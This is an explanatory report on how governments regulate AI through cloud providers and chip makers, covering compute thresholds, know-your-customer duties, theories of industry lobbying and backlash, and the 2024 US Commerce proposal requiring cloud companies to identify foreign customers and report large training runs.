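# How Compute Providers Resist AI Regulation, and What That Does to Later Rules

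## What governments ask of firms that supply computing power

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousands in data centres. A compute provider is a firm that supplies compute on a large scale to outside customers or its own teams. Since 2021 governments, mainly the United States, have tried to regulate AI through these firms and through chip makers such as Nvidia, which design and sell the chips. They have asked cloud companies to identify their customers, and chip makers to withhold some chips or keep track of them. Each of these demands is a compute-level duty, meaning a legal obligation on a supplier because of what someone else might do with the compute.

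### Why a few suppliers matter so much

Developers need compute for training, when a model learns from a large body of data, and then for inference, when the finished model answers users' requests. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have needed the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of 500 machines, puts the growth in frontier training compute at four to five times a year.

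Engineers measure compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of that size would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

Few organisations can pay for AI supercomputers. Companies' share of these machines' total performance worldwide rose from about 40% in 2019 to more than 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and about three quarters of the total was in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that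 all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%.

This concentration attracts regulators. Chips are physical objects, so officials can detect a large cluster, count its chips and restrict access to it, which is much harder with data or software. A cloud company also serves many AI developers and can identify the few that matter by how much computing power they rent. Without such a check, governments depend largely on what developers report about themselves. Egan and Heim (2023) add, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once a firm has exported it.

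### Four roles for a compute provider

Governments already use private firms as intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks verify who their customers are. Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers do similar work for AI, in four roles.

As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft. A law could hold it to a minimum standard of physical and digital security, as US law does for data centres that handle health records. As a record keeper, it would retain data on who rented how many chips and for how long, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims. If a developer declares that it is training several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares the declaration with the actual pattern of use. As an enforcer, it withholds compute, and might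 refuse to host a training run above a set size until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Record keeping is a lighter burden than verification or enforcement. It requires a firm to retain information that it mostly collects anyway, whereas verification requires it to investigate its own customers and enforcement requires it to turn paying customers away. The 2023 executive order mainly called for records and reports. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, which led to a proposed rule in 2024. But it gave providers no explicit duty to stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. For domestic customers, it relied on developers to report their own training runs.

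### What a provider can see

Cloud companies that rent out raw computing capacity, a business called Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), charge by the time and type of hardware. From the bill alone a provider can therefore estimate how much compute a customer had available:

operations available = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds rented × share of the peak actually reached

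The result is an upper limit on the computing power used to train any one model, because the customer might have spent the whole amount on one large model, divided it among ten small ones, or used it for inference. To tell these uses apart, a provider can check power consumption and network traffic, which many firms already monitor to keep their machines working. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside internet.

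Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They doubt the result would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and nobody in the tests was trying to avoid detection. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

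Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell which model is running, whether the training data included biological sequences, or whether the developer carried out a promised safety test. Cloud companies generally do not look at this material, and they sell that confidentiality as part of the service. Confidential computing techniques may eventually let customers prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret, but in 2024 they had not been shown to work in production for this purpose. Providers can therefore identify customers and count their compute mostly from existing business records, but a duty to check in detail what customers are doing conflicts with the confidentiality they sell.

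*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a provider's billing data also omits a customer's private data centre and anything the customer rents elsewhere, so a developer could split a large job among several suppliers. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the legal threshold. They also suggested that providers share information, though this might raise antitrust problems.

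Heim and colleagues thought splitting impractical at the frontier because a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the training compute of the last. If the threshold were just above existing models, they reasoned, a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten large providers to train the next generation unnoticed. This protection weakens as data centres grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 29 times the cluster in the 2024 estimate. Unless governments raise the threshold, it covers more customers each year and becomes easier to evade by splitting.

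### Who supplies, who designs and who develops

Compute-level duties fall on firms in different lines of business, and the largest firms are in several at once.

| Line of business | Main firms | What governments have sought |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, which rent out compute | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Identify customers; report very large training runs |
| Chip makers, which design AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Obtain export licences; track where chips go |
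| AI developers, which train and run models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX | Report large training runs; share safety test results |

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the kind of customer the 2024 proposal was aimed at. They own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

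Epoch AI reports that Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, most of it on TPUs, which are chips Google designs itself. Google divides that compute among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Amazon runs the cloud service AWS, designs the Trainium and Inferentia chips, builds models and has close financial ties to Anthropic. Microsoft runs the Azure cloud, develops AI itself and built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI.

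These overlaps weaken the case for treating providers as independent checkers. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a provider has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting when it is the developer or the developer's close partner. They suggested inspections and whistleblower schemes for such cases, and argued that no firm should escape a duty by labelling its use of compute as internal. The overlap also complicates the politics, because when Google or Microsoft comments on a customer-identification rule, it has an interest both as the firm that would do the checking and as a developer whose training runs the government wants to know about.

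Chip makers' interests differ from those of cloud companies. Nvidia depends heavily on the big cloud companies. According to its own disclosures, which Epoch AI collects, four or five customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue. But limits on chip exports reduce Nvidia's foreign sales, while a cloud company may gain foreign customers who rent the chips because they can no longer buy them. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, which compete with Nvidia's.

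The 2024 proposal presented compute providers as a more precise policy tool than export controls, the laws that require government permission to send specified goods or technology abroad. But any account of industry resistance also has to include chip makers, because their fights are the best documented. US export controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022, and Nvidia and its competitors have had to respond to them publicly since then.

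### How a duty becomes US law

A president can announce a policy by executive order, but such orders mostly instruct government agencies. To bind firms, an agency normally has to write a rule under powers granted by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to comment, often for 30 to 60 days. It considers the comments, answers the significant objections and publishes a final rule with an effective date. Firms can then ask a court to strike the rule down. A proposed rule binds nobody until it is final, and an agency can leave it unfinished for years.

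Export controls take effect faster because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, is exempt by statute from having to take comments before issuing a rule. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which has legal force while comments are still being collected. Firms that want to change such a rule have good reason to lobby before they have seen the text.

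Congress can also create a duty directly. Most bills fail, so members try to attach their measures to a larger bill that is almost certain to pass, most often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. The House and the Senate each write a version, and a member can add a measure on AI chips in committee or by amendment on the floor, even if it has little to do with the defence budget. Negotiators from both chambers then settle on a single text and can drop a measure without any recorded vote on it. An opponent who has lost in one chamber may therefore need to persuade only a few negotiators.

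### The expectation of a light burden and willing firms

In an early proposal, Egan and Heim called for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require compute providers to identify each company they serve and its ultimate owners, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The rule would apply only above a threshold near the compute used for the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost they put at about $50 million. They expected the regulatory burden to be low because the rule would affect few customers at a few large, well-funded providers.

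Governments could also expect some goodwill from compute providers, because one of them, Microsoft, had already asked for regulation. Its *Governing AI* (May 2023) called for an approach named KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer, know your content. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed data centres, and in sensitive cases the data centre's operator would have to know who was using the model. Microsoft also suggested that operators might report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

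Microsoft's offer was substantial and went further than many later government proposals, but it was an offer of principles. It left open who should collect and hold customers' data, and that work would account for much of the cost and legal risk. Other providers had made voluntary promises about AI safety, but a company's promise to test its own models is weak evidence that it would be willing to investigate its customers.

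Egan and Heim did warn that requirements seriously affecting privacy would "likely generate significant industry backlash", and they pointed to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. In their forecast, firms would probably cooperate with a narrow duty that relied on billing records but resist a broad or intrusive one. They also advised the government to bring in outside experts to guard against regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

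Compute-based regulation was still expected to be a light burden in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) again described it as targeted, on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The disputes of 2021 to 2026 tested both parts of the forecast, that the burden would be light and that firms would cooperate willingly.

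By 2026 the technical premise behind compute thresholds had begun to shift. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was in force, but President Trump had revoked the US executive order. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the thresholds in both, and the looser British benchmarks, did not cover inference. Developers can now make a model considerably more capable at that stage by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite a small open model that matched much larger reasoning models in this way. A rule that applies only to large training runs would miss such a system.

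Extending the four roles to inference would affect far more customers and increase privacy concerns, and Egan and Heim had expected trouble under those conditions. Training customers are few and sign large contracts for long jobs, whereas inference involves a large number of small requests, many sent by software. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate for inference.

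Goemans and colleagues think cloud-level monitoring could be useful for inference but see major hurdles. Critics have called know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy law, scanning content at the necessary scale may not be legally or commercially viable, and misuse may use too little compute to stand out. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services and would have to do the monitoring. Goemans and colleagues still recommend preparing for such monitoring, but say nobody has yet investigated its commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth.

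## Why firms resist or welcome regulation, and how to tell whether resistance worked

Egan and Heim expected firms to cooperate with a narrow duty and fight an intrusive one. But a firm's response also depends on whether its rivals carry the same burden, whether its customers can go elsewhere, and what it expects the government to demand next. Political scientists use the term "backlash" for strong resistance to a policy. In the politics of compute, it means organised resistance by firms that are subject to a duty or might become so, through lobbying, lawsuits, public campaigns or election spending.

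### What a firm stands to lose

Compliance cost is the simplest motive for resisting regulation. A cloud company that has to identify its customers needs staff, software and auditors. If cost were its only objection, a higher threshold or a later deadline would largely meet it. Objections over lost sales are harder to meet. When an export control forbids Nvidia to sell a chip in China, simpler paperwork does not restore the sale, so the company has to oppose the restriction itself.

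A reporting rule that is cheap to follow can still become expensive if it makes customers distrust the provider. If the rule binds only American providers, their foreign competitors can advertise greater confidentiality. A provider worried about this will try to limit what data it must collect and when it must hand that data over.

Regulation can also expose a provider to liability. A provider that never examines its customers can plausibly claim it didn't know what they were doing, but once the law requires it to check them, a court can ask why it missed a dangerous one. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 160 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned of compliance costs and disproportionate liability in an open letter on the European Union's AI Act. A firm with this concern may ask for a safe harbour, a clause that protects anyone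 who followed the prescribed steps.

Firms also want to keep commercial secrets. A provider's records would reveal its customers, its spare capacity and perhaps its prices. Developers have similar concerns about their data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows a California bill on disclosing AI training data. Lobbyists opposed the bill, arguing in part that disclosure could hinder competition.

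A firm may oppose a duty it could easily afford because that duty might lead to others. Much of the cost of a customer-identification system is in building it. Once a provider has one for foreign customers, extending it to domestic customers costs less, and the provider can no longer argue that the work is impossible. This motive is hard to document because a firm gains nothing by telling a regulator that the current proposal is tolerable.

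### What a firm can gain

A fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. If a customer-checking system costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $100 billion in sales and 10% at a company with $200 million. The larger company may welcome the expense if it keeps smaller competitors out of the market.

Shortly before the 2023 executive order, the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that customer checks would make it harder for newcomers to enter the cloud market. The biggest cloud companies already served banks and knew how to meet demanding audit requirements. Interconnected therefore described Microsoft and OpenAI's push for the checks as unsurprising and the result as regulatory capture, but it supported the checks as a practical way to keep compute from hostile users.

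A firm may also back a mild rule to prevent a harsher one, or a national rule to avoid a different one in every state. It may want official approval because the trust this brings helps to win cautious customers such as banks and ministries. Firms can also change their positions, as DuPont did on CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer.

One company can have several of these motives at once. Microsoft endorsed customer checks in 2023 without settling who would hold the data. A company in that position can publicly support the principle and still object to most of the draft rule that implements it, so its detailed comments on the draft are better evidence of its interests than its endorsement.

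### Who organises, who benefits and what follows

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to organise better than large groups with small ones. Imagine a rule that would save 100 million people $5 each and cost five companies $80 million each. The public's total gain of $500 million exceeds the companies' total loss of $400 million. But hardly anyone will read a 200-page proposal to save $5, and each person would benefit without helping to campaign for it, while each company has good reason to hire lawyers. Compute-level duties fit this pattern closely, since a few firms bear the cost and everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of harm from AI.

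The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often wants regulation and obtains it. The state can give an industry what no market can, such as a legal barrier against new competitors, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Stigler in discussing AI, along with a warning that the US government is severely short of staff with AI expertise. An agency without its own experts depends more on what firms tell it.

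Other writers on AI use "capture" more broadly. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, whose main worries were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The first two outcomes are close to the opposite of what Stigler described, an industry obtaining rules it wanted.

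Olson and Stigler took firms' interests largely as given. Research on policy feedback examines how an existing policy changes the interests, resources and organisation of those who later fight over policy. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), quotes E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 line that "new policies create a new politics". The usual example is Social Security, the US public pension, whose recipients became its defenders.

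Patashnik (2022) argues in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that scholars formed this picture in a less polarised era and paid too little attention to policies that mobilise their opponents. He suggests that people need a motive for a backlash, such as a concentrated cost, and the means to organise. A political opening, such as influential allies or a split among leaders, also helps. Backlash is not automatic, and a chapter of *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) covers cases where it might have been expected, including the savings and loan crisis.

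Patashnik also points out that the mere threat of backlash can make officials timid, so firms may shape a rule they never openly fight. He adds that the losers of a policy battle now have more reason to keep fighting, because a new government may reverse the result. Feedback can also strengthen regulation, because a provider that has already paid for a compliance system has an interest in making its competitors install one.

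| Theory | Backlash is likely when | Acceptance is likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Olson: concentrated interests | A few firms bear most of the cost | Many firms each bear a small cost |
| Stigler: capture | The rule costs established firms more than their rivals | The rule protects established firms from competition |
| Patashnik: policy feedback | Firms face a visible loss, can organise and have allies in government | Losses are small, or firms have already invested in complying |

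Olson's theory suggests that a handful of large cloud providers should find it easy to organise over customer checks, but it does not determine whether they will support or oppose them. Stigler's theory suggests that they will favour checks that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves. Patashnik's work implies that their position may change once the first rule is in force.

### When lobbying pays

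A firm gains by lobbying against a rule when

C < Δp × L

where C is the cost of lobbying, L is the loss that the rule would cause the firm, and Δp is the amount by which lobbying lowers the probability of the rule.

Suppose a chip maker expects a rule to cost it $10 billion and is considering a $10 million campaign against it. The campaign breaks even if it lowers the chance of the rule by 0.1 percentage points (Δp = $10 million / $10 billion). If it lowers the chance from 50% to 49.8%, it saves the firm $20 million on average, twice what the campaign cost.

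If five firms share the same $10 billion loss equally, a firm that pays for the whole $10 million campaign protects only its own $2 billion. To break even, it must cut the rule's chances of passing by 0.5 percentage points. A cut of 0.2 points would save the five firms $20 million in total, but a firm that paid alone would save only $4 million and lose $6 million overall. Each firm therefore hopes another will pay, which economists call free-riding. If 1,000 firms each stood to lose $10 million, a firm that paid alone would break even only if its campaign stopped a rule that was otherwise certain to pass.

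Unequal stakes reduce the problem. If one of the five firms bears 80% of the loss, it breaks even at 0.125 points and will pay for the campaign alone, and the others benefit without paying. Nvidia, by far the largest seller of AI chips, is in roughly this position. Firms can also share the cost. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a campaign for public funding of AIDS drugs to which drug companies contributed $5,000 each and activist groups $500 each.

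The same formula explains why a firm might support a rule. If a rule costs a firm $100 million in compliance but brings it $300 million of business from weaker rivals, L is minus $200 million and the firm gains by lobbying for the rule. Firms can also gain from delaying a rule. If the chip maker's $10 billion loss would fall evenly over ten years, each year's delay saves it $1 billion, so a $10 million campaign pays for itself if it makes a one-year delay one percentage point more likely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in making the evidence less clear to achieve such delays.

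In practice, nobody knows Δp in advance, and opponents may respond with their own campaign. But firms spend little compared with the stakes in the example. One semiconductor lobbying effort during the congressional fights over chip sales to China cost $10.5 million. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for all AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Even if all of that money went toward fighting a single $10 billion rule, it would break even at a Δp of 1.3 percentage points. A firm can therefore sensibly fund a campaign that it will almost certainly lose, so heavy spending is poor evidence that lobbying works.

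### What lobbying achieves in agencies and Congress

Studies of agency rules have often found that business has an advantage. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

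Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a less visible stage. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, reviews important rules before agencies publish them, and interest groups can ask to meet its officials. Haeder and Yackee used software to compare the draft each agency sent to OMB with the final text for more than 1,500 rules from 2005 to mid-2011. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change. Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant effect.

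The estimate for public interest groups was larger than the one for industry, at about five points, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero because these groups had lobbied on only 119 of the rules. The study is therefore good evidence that rules changed more after industry meetings, but weaker evidence that industry did better than its critics. The software also measured only how much of the text changed, not whether the changes favoured the lobbyist.

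In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether rules changed in the direction commenters wanted. They studied 25 corporate governance rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and more than 6,600 letters about them. For each material change between proposal and final rule, they identified the letters that the SEC cited in explaining it and checked whether the change matched what each writer wanted. Public companies sided with company managers in more than 96% of their letters. On average, a company's letter produced 0.354 more net changes in the writer's favour than an academic's letter did. The length and sophistication of the letters did not explain the gap, and Du and colleagues suspect that the SEC pays more attention to those who can afford to sue.

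An agency might, however, propose a stricter rule than it wants, planning to retreat regardless of the letters it receives. Du and colleagues call this explanation "regulatory theater" and tested it with share prices. When the SEC cited a company's letter in making a change that favoured managers, the company's shares fell by 0.718% relative to the market in the three days around the final rule. Shares of companies that had asked for such changes but did not get this result rose by 0.676%. Investors who had expected the retreat would have had little reason to react, so the test shows that the outcome surprised them. However, something other than the letters could have caused that outcome.

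Citations to comments are also an imperfect measure of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules. Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and concluded that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. Du and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting influence only where the SEC had changed the rule.

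Business appears to have much less influence in research centred on Congress. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues asked lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which produced an almost random sample of 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 214 competing sides and followed the issues for four years. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Together, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

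One reason is that when one side gathers money and powerful allies, the other usually does the same. Rich and poor groups are also often on the same side, so they win or lose together. Allies inside government, such as committee chairs, were more consistently linked with success. About 40% of the advocates in the sample were themselves officials.

These findings partly answer different questions. Baumgartner and colleagues mostly studied whether a policy changed at all, and acknowledged that their method probably undercounted matters handled only by agencies. The agency studies examined how the details of final rules changed. They would therefore leave out any proposal that an agency abandoned under pressure, and may miss the industry's biggest successes.

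Baumgartner and colleagues also found that existing policy is hard to change. After four years, it had stayed the same on about six issues in ten. A firm that opposes a proposed compute-level duty starts with this advantage but loses it once BIS issues an interim final rule, because the new rule is then the existing policy.

Research on AI lobbying is newer and covers activity more than results. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). The advocacy group counted anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The number citing data centres rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, according to Sludge's (2026) report on the same analysis.

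Such counts can mislead. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the newsletter writer cainhillier searched lobbying disclosures for preemption of state AI laws (federal law overriding them) and found that nearly all the earlier matches concerned financial institutions. Disclosures also show which issues a firm lobbied on, but not necessarily which side it took. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on issues that included export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but it has publicly argued for strict controls on chips.

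Tran and colleagues tested the theory that AI firms might capture regulators by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. They examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to them.

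The result counts against the idea that AI firms win by overwhelming officials with research, at least in public comments. It does not show whether the comments changed any rule, and companies have other channels. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* pointed most often to agenda-setting, in 15 of 17 interviews. A company that helps decide which problems officials work on may have little need to fight over the wording of a rule.

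### How to separate influence from coincidence

An agency may have its own reasons for softening a rule that firms opposed. Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, has warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Firms also choose which rules to fight. Lobbying will look more effective than it is if they lobby hardest where officials are already wavering, and less effective if they focus on the rules that governments are most determined to pass. Much of the lobbying also happens in private, where researchers cannot observe it.

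Comparing drafts shows whether a bill's text moved towards a firm's requests. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* compares drafts of the California bill. Committee amendments first reduced the required disclosure from "a description" of the training data to "a high-level summary". After lobbyists argued that disclosure could harm competition and that some terms were vague, the Senate version added exemptions and let developers report data points in general ranges. Opponents then objected to the bill's broad definition of AI, and the Senate limited it to generative AI.

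The evidence that resistance worked is stronger when a draft adopts an unusual exemption or a firm's own wording, while small corrections are weak evidence. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of comments on economically important US rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. An assessment also has to include what the firm asked for and did not get, because otherwise a partial defeat will look like a success.

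Timing can rule out some explanations. If officials dropped a clause before a firm first objected, the objection did not cause the change, though private contact or fear of opposition might have. To establish the order of events, researchers can use OMB's logs of its meetings with outside groups about rules under review, which it has had to keep since 1993. For BIS rules that take effect without prior comment, they may need leaked drafts or company disclosures.

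Comparing a firm's private and public statements helps establish what it wanted. A company that tells Congress a rule would be ruinous, but tells its investors the effect would be small, has probably exaggerated to one of them. Technology companies tried to influence the EU's AI Act both publicly and covertly, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Differences between a firm's statements reveal its motives, but they do not prove that its lobbying succeeded.

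A change of government is often the most serious rival explanation. In the model Haeder and Yackee used to estimate the effect of industry meetings, rules issued under President George W. Bush changed about six points less during review than those under President Obama, a larger difference than the one associated with two extra industry meetings. If a new president revokes both the duties that firms fought and similar duties that they ignored, lobbying adds little to the explanation. Lobbying is a more likely cause if the president keeps most of a policy and removes only the clauses that firms opposed. Firms may also have helped elect that president, in which case the change of government is partly a result of their resistance.

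To show that an early fight weakened a later rule, researchers need evidence that connects the two. For example, the sponsor of a new bill might drop a clause and cite an earlier defeat, or firms might reuse a coalition they built for the first fight. A weaker second rule is not enough evidence on its own, because officials may have learned that the first rule was unworkable, or the technology may have changed.

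## The US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

The US plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers began with an executive order that was aimed at hackers and did not deal with AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, directing the Commerce Department to propose identification rules.

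President Biden added AI requirements in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order also extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers, firms that buy capacity from an American cloud company and sell it on.

Commerce put both orders into a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. The two aims fitted together badly, because a rule meant to catch hackers has to cover almost every account, while one meant to find frontier training runs need only cover the few customers who use tens of thousands of chips for months. A hacker may need just one cheap server for an hour. Egan and Heim had expected a light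 burden because their scheme applied only above a high compute threshold, but Commerce's identity checks had no threshold.

Businesses had already influenced the text. Commerce received 21 comments when it first asked for views in September 2021, and it reported that commenters generally supported checking all prospective customers. Some supporters wanted a very wide rule. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued that it should cover web hosting and domain registration, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024). The coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, disagreed. Other commenters warned about cost or said that skilled hackers would evade the checks. Commerce then left out verification of national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome, and excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American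 providers. It also let each company design its own procedures and apply for an exemption.

### What the rule would have required

The rule covered any service on which a customer could run software "that is not predefined", including free trials. Commerce thought this included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic. The rule excluded domain name registration.

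Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The provider would first find out whether a prospective customer and its beneficial owners (those who control it or own at least 25% of it) were US persons. It would collect each foreigner's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then use documents or other means to verify the customer's identity until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Its procedures would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close the account if verification failed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its programme to Commerce every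 year.

A provider would have to make sure each foreign reseller ran a similar programme, and give Commerce the reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. If a reseller did not fix a known problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

*AI training reports.* A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction with a foreigner that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model, if it knew of the transaction or was aware of a high probability of one. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices, including any breach in the past four years that had exposed the model. An American company would also have to file a report if it paid for a stake in a foreign developer partly in computing credits and had reason to believe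 the developer would use them to train a covered model.

If the Commerce Secretary found a pattern of malicious use, the Secretary could impose "special measures" that forbade or set conditions on accounts held by a particular foreigner or by people in a particular country. The Secretary would first have to weigh the competitive harm to American providers. A measure would last up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have at least 180 days before they had to apply it.

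*Exemptions.* The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification programme, but not from the AI reports, by approving its programme for deterring abuse. The provider would then look for warning signs in customers' behaviour instead of checking their identities. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry consortium to share data. It could revoke an exemption at any time.

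The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

In Heim and colleagues' terms, the rule would have made providers record keepers and verifiers. They would have acted as enforcers mainly against resellers and the targets of special measures.

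### What Commerce thought it would cost

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how many firms the rule would cover. The lower estimate includes only a core group of cloud providers. The upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although Commerce thought most of these did not sell cloud services.

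| Commerce's assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms potentially affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| Firms that would run an identification programme | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one check (about 20 minutes of a manager's time) | $39 | $39 |
| Programme updates per year | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost per year | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

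In the high estimate, identity checks would cost $71.5 million a year (1,837 firms × 1,000 accounts × about $39), and keeping the written programmes up to date would cost slightly more. The average cost is about $93,000 per firm, which is trivial for Amazon or Microsoft. Commerce could not estimate the benefits in dollars because it did not know how many attacks used rented American servers.

The weakest assumption is that a provider gets a thousand new foreign accounts a year. That may be realistic for a small reseller, but a large cloud company lets anyone with a payment card sign up online. Checking a million accounts a year at Commerce's price of $39 each would cost a single provider $39 million.

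### Who objected, and what they asked for

Commerce had received 522 comments by the deadline of 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Akin still expected a final rule.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, raised the broadest objections. It asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself (Voci, 2024). Failing that, it wanted the Commerce Department to drop the identification programme or narrow it to customers from "countries of concern", with lighter duties for small providers. The Chamber preferred the exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes, and wanted firm deadlines, a right of appeal and at least two years to comply after a decision. It also wanted the department to handle the AI reports in a separate rule.

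Eleven associations made most of the same requests in a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). They included the main American technology lobbies as well as Japanese and German industry groups. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition signed the letter, but in its own filing it asked Commerce to withdraw the whole rule.

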